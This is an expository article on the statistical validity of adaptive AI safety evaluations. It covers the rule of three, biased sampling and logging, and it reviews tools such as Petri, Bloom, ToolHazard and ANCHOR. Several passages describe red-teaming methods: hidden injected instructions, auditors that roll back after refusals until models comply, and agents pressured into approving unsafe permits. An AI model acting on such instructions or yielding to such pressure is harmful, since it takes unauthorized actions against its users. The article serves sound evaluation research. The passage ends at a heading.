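# Statistical validity of safety evaluations whose environments adapt to the tested model

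## What changes when a safety test responds to the model

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a set of trials that people run, usually before release, to learn whether the system does things it should not do. In many evaluations, the system attempts a fixed list of tasks and a grader counts the failures. In an *adaptive evaluation*, the tested system's earlier behavior influences later test content, the choice of tests or the decision to stop. For example, a person or another AI model may watch what the system does and pick the next task accordingly. Adaptive evaluations find failures quickly, but they break assumptions behind the ordinary formulas for statistical uncertainty. As a result, the same failure percentage, or the same absence of failures, can support a much weaker claim than it would after a fixed test.

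A company might connect a language model to its employees' email, calendars and shared files so that the model can act as an office agent, carrying out requests such as clearing an inbox. The company wants to know how often the agent takes unauthorized actions, meaning actions that neither the user nor company policy permits. Examples include deleting messages that the legal department has ordered staff to keep and forwarding a contract to an outside address.

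The agent is the *target* of the test. The *auditor* is the person, program or model that chooses or builds the test situations. Each situation is a *scenario*, which includes everything the agent meets, such as the instruction, a mailbox of invented messages, the tools for reading and deleting them, and perhaps a simulated colleague who answers questions. A *rollout* is one complete run of the agent in a scenario. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two rollouts of the same scenario can end differently.

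After each rollout, a *judge*, human or model, decides whether the agent did something unauthorized. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), for example, a judge model scores agents on ordinary email tasks using the user's instruction and the full record of the agent's tool calls. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) combines hand-written rules with a model judge, because an agent may attempt something unsafe without finishing it and so leave no trace in the files.

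Finally, the *deployment distribution* is the mix of situations that the agent will meet in real use, with their frequencies. It is hard to obtain. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) approximated it by sampling user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations and having the unreleased model write the next reply. A company with a new office agent has no such logs and must guess the distribution.

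### Zero failures in 300 rollouts

Before computing anything, the company has to choose its *estimand*, the exact quantity that the reported number should estimate. "The failure rate" could mean the rate on the particular scenarios in the test or the rate over all the requests that employees will send. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and shows that the two need different confidence intervals. The interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it also accounts for chance variation in which questions ended up in the test.

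Suppose the company cares about the wider population. The auditor draws 300 requests at random from the deployment distribution and runs the agent once on each, and the judge finds no unauthorized action. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, each rollout would be clean with probability 0.99, and all 300 would be clean with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. At any higher failure rate, this probability would be even lower. The company may therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

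For $n$ clean rollouts the bound is the rate $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. This is close to $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. AI testers now use it too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the smallest sufficient number of trials for a 1% rate, and the plan for *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim of damage below 1%.

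The bound still allows a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly two unauthorized actions a day in an office that sends the agent 200 requests daily. An agent that fails once in a thousand requests will pass 300 rollouts without a failure 74% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 2,995 rollouts, by Kaur's calculation.

A 95% *confidence interval* (here zero to 1%) comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, produces an interval containing the true value at least 95% of the time. A *Type I error* is the rejection of a true hypothesis. If the company rejects the hypothesis "this agent fails at least 1% of the time" whenever 300 rollouts show no failures, it will wrongly clear such an agent at most 4.9% of the time. Both guarantees apply to the whole procedure, including what the evaluator would have done had the results been different, so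 adaptation matters even when the final record looks identical to one from a fixed test.

The calculation used three assumptions.

- **Independent draws.** Each rollout has to be a fresh draw. Suppose the 300 rollouts were really ten scenarios run thirty times each, and the agent nearly always did the same thing in a given scenario. The company would then have something like ten observations, and the upper bound would be about 26%.
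- **A fixed distribution.** All the scenarios have to come from one unchanging mix, and for a claim about deployment that mix has to be the deployment distribution.
- **A sample size set in advance.** Imagine an auditor who dismisses every failure as a glitch, restarts the count at zero and stops after 300 clean rollouts in a row. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will always pass this test in the end, after about 1,900 rollouts on average.

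(A fourth assumption, that the judge recognizes failures when they happen, applies to every evaluation, adaptive or not.)

### Where adaptation enters

A safety test can adapt to the model within a single rollout, between rollouts, or between model versions. The harm to statistical validity differs a good deal among the three.

*Within a rollout*, the scenario reacts to the agent. When the agent declines to delete the protected messages, the simulated colleague may insist that the legal department has already agreed. Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom let one model conduct this kind of exchange with another. The zero-failure bound can still hold. If every rollout starts from scratch, with a scenario drawn the same way and the same rules governing the colleague, the 300 results are still independent draws from one distribution. Such a test is a *frozen procedure*, meaning that the evaluator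 fixes the whole procedure, including its rules for adapting, before the measured runs begin. The link to deployment is less certain, because the 1% now describes an agent dealing with that particular simulated colleague, and real colleagues may push harder or hardly at all.

Independence also fails if the evaluator counts related messages as separate trials. Kaur points out that a hundred messages amount to one trial if an expert adjusts each one to the model's last reply. Counting them as a hundred trials inflates the sample size a hundredfold. A second trial requires the expert, or preferably a different one, to start over without using anything from the first.

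*Between rollouts*, the auditor uses earlier results to choose the next scenarios. After one failure involving protected messages, the auditor writes ten more scenarios about protected messages and drops the calendar tasks, which have gone well. Scenario 50 now depends on the results of scenarios 1 to 49, so the scenarios are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. The sample size usually isn't fixed in advance either, because an auditor who chooses scenarios based on results tends to decide when to stop the same way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, with practitioners often assembling as few as 10 to 50 cases and deciding along the way what to test and when to finish. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every result and stops only at the first rejection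 is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Scenarios chosen based on earlier results also cannot support conclusions about the target's average performance, however many there are.

A safety test can also respond to the model through changes to its scoring rules. *OpenAgentSafety* acknowledges that good rules for detecting unsafe behavior often need several rounds of revision based on what agents do. Such revision is sensible, but results scored while the rules were still changing do not all measure the same thing.

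*Between model versions*, the developers respond to the test by fixing the failures it found, then run it again. Suppose the office agent fails in 200 different kinds of situation, each of which makes up one request in 10,000, so its total failure rate is 2%. A random test of 300 scenarios will find about six failures, nearly always of six different kinds. The developers repair those six and rerun the same 300 scenarios, which now produce no failures. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%, but the true rate is 1.94%. The bound is wrong even though nobody cheated. The scenarios were a proper random sample when the auditor drew them, but not for the new version, because the developers had shaped it around them. A fresh random set of 300 would have only about a 0.3% chance of producing no failures.

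Real failures are rarely so evenly scattered, and a good repair often fixes more than the case that prompted it, so the example is close to a worst case. But the problem does occur in practice. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stay on their feet and then replayed the starting poses from which earlier versions had fallen. This often found remaining failures efficiently, but for one of the five humanoids it found none, even though that humanoid still fell from other poses. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, argue more generally that once a test has exposed a leaked key or a deleted database, a developer can patch or plan for it, so the remaining risk lies in kinds of failure that have not yet come up.

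### Why evaluators adapt anyway

Random testing is impractical for finding rare failures. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about $3/p$ random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs with probability $p$. The median humanoid in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues fell once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluator with an ordinary budget would have seen no falls. A 95% chance of seeing one would have required over 300,000 episodes, more than the researchers had used to train the humanoid.

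They instead trained a predictor on earlier, clumsier versions of the same humanoid, which fell often enough to learn from, and then started the finished one from the poses the predictor rated most dangerous. In the median case, this method needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a fall, and 198 times fewer to find a crash in a driving simulator. For the humanoid, the expected search time dropped from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The gain depends on the weak versions failing in ways related to how the strong one fails. The researchers also knew exactly how often each starting pose should occur, which let them convert the results of a biased search back into a failure rate. An auditor writing scenarios for an office agent seldom knows how often each scenario should occur.

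A safety test can easily miss rare prompts that a language model will receive in deployment, because deployment is so much larger than any test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt so rare that a million test prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. Labor also limits testing. When an expert has to read each transcript, it may only be possible to review 50 cases, and it would make little sense to use them on routine calendar requests.

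So evaluators will keep adapting their tests, and they are right to. Published guidance lags behind this practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers existing automated tests. It recommends that evaluators who refine a protocol document each iteration, but it does not cover adversarial testing, tests of agents or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, and the office-agent evaluation is all three.

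### Two ways to misread the result

Suppose that in an adaptive evaluation of the office agent, the auditor discovers that the agent deletes protected messages when a manager presses for speed. The auditor writes 100 variations of this scenario, and the judge counts 40 failures. That 40% is an *elicitation rate*, the share of rollouts in this test suite that the judge scored as showing the behavior. The deployment rate also depends on how often real requests resemble these scenarios. If one request in 10,000 does, and the agent fails in 40% of those, the problem will affect 4 requests in 100,000. If one in 50 does, the same failure rate means 800 in 100,000. In a real example from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a 90% refusal rate for sexual content and a 90% refusal rate for violent extremism look equivalent on a benchmark, but the expected frequencies of harmful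 exposure differ by a factor of about ten once the calculation includes how often people make each kind of request.

Hard cases can be a poor guide to whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a given misbehavior would become more or less common after a new release, counting only behaviors whose real frequency then changed by at least half. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models handled them badly gave the right direction 54% of the time, close to chance, while representative traffic gave it 92% of the time. The selected prompts also came from real users, so artificial wording cannot explain the gap, and the selection is the more likely cause. The comparison covers only categories of disallowed content. Representative sampling also made a large error, underestimating one misbehavior in GPT-5.4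 by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

The opposite mistake is to read a clean search as proof of safety. Suppose the auditor tries 300 scenarios, following every hint of weakness, and finds no failures. The auditor cannot use the rule of three to report an upper bound of 1%, because the scenarios came from no fixed distribution. The scenarios being harder than average does not justify a tighter bound either. Kaur shows that without an assumption connecting the test to deployment, a clean result puts no upper limit on the deployment failure rate, because the failures may all lie in situations the test never covered. If every scenario was about email, for example, the agent could still be sharing confidential files every day. Zhou and colleagues note that finding a group of situations in which a system does badly proves that it is not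 robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is.

The value of a search that finds nothing harmful depends on how good the search was, a problem medicine has long faced. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. For an AI agent, the number of attempts that deployment allows also matters. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. Under their assumptions, that record can support a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in 185 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the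 same forty failures can support that claim for only ten attempts.

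## How adaptive evaluations generate their scenarios

Most adaptive safety tests of language models now use another language model as the auditor. The tools differ in which parts of a scenario respond to the tested model, and this determines what an evaluator can later compute from the results. Any correction for biased sampling requires each scenario's *selection probability*, meaning how likely the auditor was to choose it, but most current tools don't produce this number.

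### Petri

Anthropic released Petri as an open-source tool in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

An audit begins with a *seed instruction*, a short description of what the auditor model should try. In the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user who is entering a manic episode and wants support for reckless plans. From the seed, the auditor plans a scenario, writes the target's system message (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), declares any tools the scenario needs and sends the first user message. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result and no code runs. The auditor reads each of the target's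 replies before writing the next message or tool result. This continues until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit, which is 30 by default in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version. For the office agent, a seed might be one sentence about a manager who wants protected messages deleted by noon, and the auditor would invent the manager, the mailbox and the deadline.

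The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, which removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's. For example, if the target firmly warns the manic user against emptying a savings account, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. At the end, a judge model reads all the branches as one transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy.

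A transcript with rollbacks therefore contains several attempts. If the office agent failed independently in 10% of attempts, an auditor that tried five branches would see at least one failure in 41% of transcripts. The rate could well be higher, because the auditor learns from each branch. The number of attempts also depends on the target. The auditor's instructions in the manic-episode seed are to roll back liberally whenever the target declines or is lukewarm, so a more cautious model faces more attempts than a compliant one. To allow statistical inference later, the evaluator has to log every branch, where it started and what the auditor had seen by then. A simpler option is to switch rollback off for the measured runs.

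Petri runs its seeds in parallel, so the auditor carries nothing from one audit to the next. The adaptation between audits comes from the people who write the seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers added 70 seeds to the original 111 and rewrote many of the old ones after reading transcripts. They also recommend testing drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. This works well for writing seeds that provoke misbehavior, but it means that earlier models' behavior has shaped the set.

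The published comparison ran each of 181 seeds with two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, so all 1,086 scores per target come from the same 181 seeds. Anthropic calls the frequency of seeds that could elicit a given behavior "largely arbitrary" and advises reading the scores mainly as comparisons between models. An evaluator should keep each seed's version history, including discarded drafts and the models used to test them. The evaluator should also record the settings of the optional realism filter, which makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, because the filter changes what the target sees.

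An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it is deployed in, with that software's system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still makes up nearly all the tool results, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. Dish brings individual scenarios closer to deployment, but it does not show how often each kind of scenario occurs there.

### Bloom

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests for one behavior at a time, in four stages. A configuration file controls all four stages and contains a description of the behavior, any example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings.

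1. In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes an account of how the behavior arises and why it matters.
2. In *ideation*, a model writes the scenarios, specifying the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt and how the behavior might show itself.
3. In the *rollout* stage, a model plays the user and simulates the tools, reacting to the target until the behavior appears or the turns run out.
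4. In *judgment*, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behavior, and another model writes a report on the whole suite.

The published benchmarks cover four behaviors and 16 models, with three suites of 100 rollouts for each combination of behavior and model, or 19,200 rollouts in total. A rollout counts toward the elicitation rate if it scores at least 7 out of 10. The error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites, which is a rough measure because it is calculated from only three numbers. If suite results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. The evaluator should therefore save the score of every rollout as well as the three suite averages.

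Under Gupta and colleagues' division of work, a researcher would typically use Petri to discover that a behavior exists, then Bloom to measure how widespread it is. Bloom's rollout model adapts to each reply while trying to bring out the behavior, so their statement that Bloom runs its scenarios "naturally without steering" is true only in the sense that it lacks Petri's rollback and similar devices. Bloom is better suited to measurement because no rollout's result affects the next scenario. Once the configuration is final, Bloom is close to a frozen procedure, and new suites are fresh draws from the same generator.

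Before that point, researchers are supposed to generate sample evaluations and adjust the configuration until the samples capture what they want to study. If the target model took part in those trials, its behavior has influenced the test. The log should list which models took part, and the reported rate should exclude the trial rollouts.

Ending a rollout as soon as the behavior appears also affects the result, because the target gets no chance to correct itself. In tests of whether models favor their own work, elicitation tended to be less successful in conversations longer than one turn, where models could correct a biased first answer. So the log needs to record the turn at which each rollout stopped and why.

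The scores also depend on which models run the test. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write one set of scenarios and gave it to four rollout models. Some of the targets had instructions to show a quirk, such as growing steadily peppier during a conversation. When GPT-5 conducted the rollouts, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points for the other rollout models. An evaluator using only GPT-5 would have nearly missed the quirk. The ideation model matters too. When asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

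Rankings of target models were somewhat more stable. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For self-preference, W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every configuration, so the instability was mostly among the other models. The researchers recommend always citing a Bloom result with its configuration.

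In the current version of Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the evaluator generates scenarios first and saves them as files, which people can read, edit and reuse. The evaluator can therefore give every target the same starting material. Rollback is off by default, and there is a limit of 15 turns. Running the same scenarios again shows how much the target's behavior varies on them, while generating new suites also shows how much the scenarios vary. The log should identify scenarios that are variations of one another. In one diversity setting that Gupta and colleagues tested, a suite of 50 consisted of ten base scenarios and four variations of each.

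### Earlier methods with an explicit objective

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, generated adaptive environments well before Petri. They define the generator's target with a formula, whereas in Petri the target depends on the seed and the auditor's judgment. The choice of formula largely determines which failures the generator finds.

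In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to train agents in useful environments without designing each one by hand. In their main experiment, an agent has to reach a goal in a grid, and a second network, the *adversary*, places the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Random placement rarely produces anything like a maze. An adversary trained only to lower the agent's reward, called a *minimax* adversary, can easily do so by walling off the goal.

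Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent on the adversary's side. The adversary tries to maximize the *regret*, the difference between the two agents' rewards in the same environment $\theta$:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = U^{\theta}(\text{antagonist}) - U^{\theta}(\text{protagonist})$$

Here the protagonist is the agent in training, the antagonist is the adversary's ally and $U^{\theta}$ is the reward each collects. In each round, the adversary builds an environment and both agents try it several times. The algorithm calculates the regret as the antagonist's highest reward minus the protagonist's average reward. If the goal is unreachable, both get nothing and the regret is zero. The adversary and antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Because quick solutions earn more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest task that the antagonist can solve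 and the protagonist cannot. The tasks therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

On two difficult hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the minimax adversary managed 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts never succeeded. These numbers measure how well the agents learned, so they are only indirect evidence about testing, but they suggest that the three generators produce very different environments.

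*Adaptive stress testing* comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Their simulator includes random disturbances, and a model gives the probability of each one. Some failure is nearly always reachable (an oncoming car can swerve into any driver's lane at the last moment), so they looked for the most likely failure. Among all sequences of disturbances that end in a failure, the method searches for the one that maximizes

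$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. In the version for collision avoidance that *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, a failure is two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search need not find the most likely failure of all. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search in earlier work, and did so more efficiently. The algorithm and its budget therefore belong in the log.

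Three invented scenarios for the office agent show how much the objective matters.

| Scenario | Share of requests | Target fails | Reference agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies conflict, so any action breaks one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| A manager's approval names the wrong mailbox | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 5% |
| A vague request to clear out old mail | 1 in 50 | 2% | 2% |

A minimax adversary would choose the policy conflict, which no agent could handle correctly. PAIRED would choose the wrong mailbox, where the gap between the agents is 55 percentage points. A search for the most likely failure would choose the vague request, which leads to 4 failures per 10,000 requests, compared with 0.6 for the wrong mailbox. PAIRED would never choose the vague request, because both agents fail on it equally often. Lee and colleagues accept the same limitation in a variant of their method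 that looks for failures of a new system that an older one avoids. The variant is useful for checking an update, but it misses any weakness the two versions share.

Adaptive stress testing provides a probability for each failure it finds, which Petri and Bloom cannot. This is the probability of one route to failure under the disturbance model, so it is only a lower bound on the total failure rate. If that route has a probability of one in a million, a thousand other routes with the same probability would bring the total to about one in a thousand. The probability that the search selects a route is different, and it changes as the search learns. An evaluator needs both probabilities to estimate a failure rate from a biased search, as Uesato and colleagues did for their humanoids.

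### Scenario generators for agents in 2026

Several systems from 2026 generate tests for tool-using agents. They differ mainly in how much of the test is fixed before the target enters it.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) fixes the most in advance. For each of 16 kinds of risk, experts wrote seven scenarios and a language model expanded them into 100 candidates, of which the researchers kept 60 after automated quality checks. Every target faces the same bank of 1,072 scenarios. The evaluation adapts during the rollout, when an attacker model writes user messages in response to what the agent has done. In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit with a summary that wrongly lists all inspections as complete. The agent checks the records and finds that a fire inspection is still pending, but it approves the permit after two more messages press it to hurry.

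Twelve agents went through every scenario twice, once with a prompt saying they were trusted to act independently and once with a safety warning. On average, they behaved unsafely in 47.1% of rollouts. The two Claude models were below 10% and Llama-3.3-70B was above 80%. Jia and colleagues call the share of unsafe rollouts an *attack success rate*, a term that usually means the share of adversarial attempts, or of goals, that succeed under a stated rule. They count every rollout that the judge labels unsafe as a success. The designers chose to give each kind of risk the same weight in the average, and these weights need not match any deployment.

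Rollouts in the main experiment had at most four turns. When the researchers reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten, the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% for failures that build up over many steps. The measured unsafe share therefore depends on the turn limit. Their log is a good model for others because it contains the attacker's messages, the target's outputs, every tool call and result, each change to the simulated environment and the final response.

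In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the tested agent's behavior can influence the scenario before the attack begins. The paper studies instructions that an attacker hides in data the agent will read, such as an email or a database record. A language model first writes each environment as a working program, so the same action always has the same effect. An attacker model then examines how the agent carries out a harmless task and places an instruction where the agent will read it. Programs check the final state of the environment, so scoring needs no judge model during the test. The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments. GPT-5's attack success rate ranged from 1% to 59% across six standard ways of presenting the hidden instruction.

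Those rates apply only where an attack could reach the agent. Mou and colleagues started with 51 test environments and dropped 23 in which the agent would not have encountered a hidden instruction during the task. If the tasks had been spread evenly over all 51 and the attack had always failed in those 23, GPT-5's highest rate would have been about 32%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs the excluded cases to calculate one from the other. The log should therefore include those cases, along with the harmless runs that guided where the instructions were placed.

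*ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) adapts the most. It turns descriptions of crimes from US court records into tasks for agents that work through the command line. An auditor plays a persistent malicious user. When the agent refuses, the auditor returns to the last point where the agent was cooperating and tries a different approach, keeping a record of what failed. The eight models tested often refused direct requests, but all of their refusal rates fell to 0% against this auditor.

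That is strong evidence that refusing a direct request does not protect against a determined user. It is less useful for comparing models, because an auditor that keeps trying will eventually succeed against any target with some chance of complying. A model that complies with 5% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of complying at least once in 59 attempts, and it would then get the same final score as a model that complied immediately. The log therefore has to show how many attempts each success took, and the limit on attempts should be the same for every target. Song and Qi also trained part of their auditor to get its requests past another model's refusals, but they held out 300 tasks for the evaluation. The log should record this kind of split too.

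### What to log

Each generator has its own requirements, but some records are necessary for all of them, and most are impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

- Save every scenario in the order of its creation, including those that the evaluator rejected, edited or never ran, with the reason.
- For each choice the auditor made, save the earlier results available to it at the time. Petri's logs already include the auditor's reasoning and tool calls for each audit.
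- Save the exact versions and settings of the auditor, target and judge, along with all prompts, filters and limits on turns or attempts.
- Save complete rollouts, with all branches and intermediate tool results, and note what ended each one.
- Save the judge's original scores, so that someone else can apply a different threshold.
- Wherever chance decides which scenario comes next, save the probability of each option at that moment.

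The last item is easy to satisfy if a program draws scenarios from a saved bank. Suppose the company has 1,000 scenarios for its office agent and the auditor has marked 50 as promising. For each rollout, the program draws from the whole bank with probability 0.2 and from the promising 50 with probability 0.8. Each promising scenario has a selection probability of $0.2/1000 + 0.8/50 = 0.0162$, and each of the others has 0.0002. The auditor can update its list after every result, as long as the log shows which list was used for each draw.

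No similar calculation works for an auditor that writes freely. A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so one could in principle compute the probability of a particular text. But the probability of a scenario is the combined probability of all the texts that describe effectively the same scenario, and there are too many of them to add up.

| Generator | What responds to the target | Are selection probabilities known? |
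|---|---|---|
| Petri | Messages, tool results and rollbacks; people also revise seeds after reading transcripts | No |
| Bloom, new scenarios | Messages, tool results and length of the rollout | No, but new suites come from the same generator |
| Bloom, saved scenarios | Messages and tool results | Yes within the saved set, if each scenario runs equally often |
| PAIRED | The whole environment, as the adversary learns | Computable from the adversary network, if someone saves each version |
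| Adaptive stress testing | The sequence of disturbances | Only if the search records them; the disturbance model gives the probability in use |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | The attacker's messages and the tool results | Yes within the bank, where each scenario runs equally often |
| ToolHazard | Where the attacker places its instruction, and which environments stay in | No |
| ANCHOR | Wording, order of steps and number of attempts | No |

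## Choosing the claim that the evaluation will support

An evaluator should choose the claim before the scenarios, because different claims need different sampling. A search that proves the office agent can delete protected messages may be useless for estimating how often it does so. Evaluators usually want to support one of six claims.

| Claim | Example for the office agent | Sampling it needs |
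|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | A simulated manager got the agent to delete protected messages | Any, including free search |
| Failure rate under a frozen procedure | The agent fails in 12% of rollouts under this configuration | Independent rollouts, with nothing carried from one to the next |
| Failure rate in deployment | The agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100 real requests | Random draws from real requests, or a known correction for the bias |
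| No sizable group of situations falls below a threshold | In every kind of request that makes up at least 1% of traffic, the agent behaves properly at least 95% of the time | Enough rollouts from each group, or a search that would find a bad group |
| This auditor found nothing within a stated budget | Testers found no unauthorized action in 40 hours | A budget set in advance and a record of every attempt |
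| One model is safer than another | The new version fails less often than the old one | The same quantity for both models, with comparable judging |

One genuine failure is enough to show that the model can fail, however the auditor found it. The auditor's main task is therefore to check that the failure is genuine by reading the transcript, confirming that the scenario prohibited the action, and rerunning the scenario. Even if the failure recurs only once in 200 reruns, it still supports the claim that the model can fail.

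The threshold claim has to specify a minimum group size, as Zhou and colleagues do in their formal version. Otherwise any single scenario on which the agent fails would count as a bad group. If the company names twenty groups in advance, it can draw 59 random requests from each. If the agent fails on more than 5% of a group's requests, the chance of seeing no failures in that group's sample is below 5%. So 1,180 rollouts without a failure support the claim for all twenty groups, but not for groups nobody named. For example, if requests in French made up 1% of each group and the agent failed on 10% of them, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing no failures in all 1,180 rollouts.

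The budget claim describes a search, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Repeating the whole search does let an evaluator estimate how often such a search finds a failure. If ten teams, drawn at random from a pool of testers, each spend 40 hours and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such team would find one is 26%. Zhou and colleagues also state the budget and threshold claims as hypotheses that an evaluator can test while choosing scenarios freely.

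### When an ordinary confidence interval is valid

In a frozen procedure, a generator draws a scenario $X_i$ from a fixed distribution for each rollout. The auditor and target then exchange messages, and the judge records $Y_i = 1$ for a failure or 0 otherwise. If $U_i$ stands for all the other chance events in the auditor, target and judge, then

$$Y_i = f(X_i, U_i)$$

The function $f$ can be extremely complicated and can include an auditor that changes its story after every reply. As long as $f$ stays the same across rollouts and the pairs $(X_i, U_i)$ are independent draws from one distribution, every rollout has the same failure probability $p$, and the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. With 12 failures in 100 rollouts, the standard exact 95% interval for $p$ runs from 6% to 20%.

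This $p$ belongs to the whole combination of generator, auditor, target and judge, so the interval doesn't extend to deployment.

The argument generally fails once results affect later rollouts. Suppose there are ten kinds of scenario, and the agent fails 60% of the time on one kind and 2% of the time on each of the others. An even mix would give a failure rate of 7.8%. Suppose the auditor instead repeats the same kind after each failure and picks a kind at random after each clean rollout. Each visit to the bad kind then lasts 2.5 rollouts on average, compared with 1.02 for the others, and the failure rate settles at 14.4%. More rollouts only narrow the interval around 14.4%. If the auditor tested only the bad kind after identifying it, the rate would end up near 60%.

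An evaluator who knows the probability of each choice can correct for this. Another option is to treat each search as one trial. The company could run 30 searches of 50 rollouts each, all starting from scratch with the same instructions. If 12 searches find an unauthorized action, the estimated success rate for such searches is 40%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 59%. This is inefficient, since 1,500 rollouts yield only 30 observations, but the auditor can adapt freely within each search.

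### Which rates Bloom and Petri can support

Each Bloom suite is a new draw, but the scenarios within it are not independent, because they all come from a single account of the behavior. If that account focuses on pressure from managers, the whole suite probably will too. Writing many scenarios together may also have the opposite effect, because the model can avoid repeating itself. The safe choice is to treat each suite as one observation.

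Treating rollouts rather than suites as independent can make the interval much too narrow. Suppose three suites of 100 rollouts give elicitation rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. An evaluator who treats all 300 rollouts as independent would report an interval of about 34% to 46%. An interval calculated from the three suite averages would be 15% to 65%. Running ten suites of 30 would be a better use of the same 300 rollouts. If suites vary as much as those three suggest, the interval would shrink to roughly 31% to 49%.

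An evaluator who saves one suite and reuses it can instead make a claim about that suite alone. If the agent always fails on 40 of 100 saved scenarios and never on the other 60, every rerun will give 40%, so the rate on this set is certain. As an estimate for all the scenarios that the generator could have written, 40 out of 100 has an interval of 30% to 50%, even if the scenarios are independent. In practice, results on the same scenario can vary between runs. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, the ones with middling average scores varied most.

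The choice of claim can change the conclusion about how two models compare. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population that the questions represent.

It is hard to say what wider population Petri's seeds represent, because people wrote them to cover many worrying behaviors and didn't draw them at random. Suppose 12 of the original 111 seeds gave the office agent a chance to delete protected messages, and it did so in six of them, or 5.4% of the set. If none of the 70 seeds added in Petri 2.0 involved deletion, the rate would fall to 3.3% with no change in the agent. This is why Anthropic puts little weight on absolute scores. An interval can still describe chance variation in the average over one fixed set of seeds, provided each audit starts fresh.

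### Attack success rates as estimates

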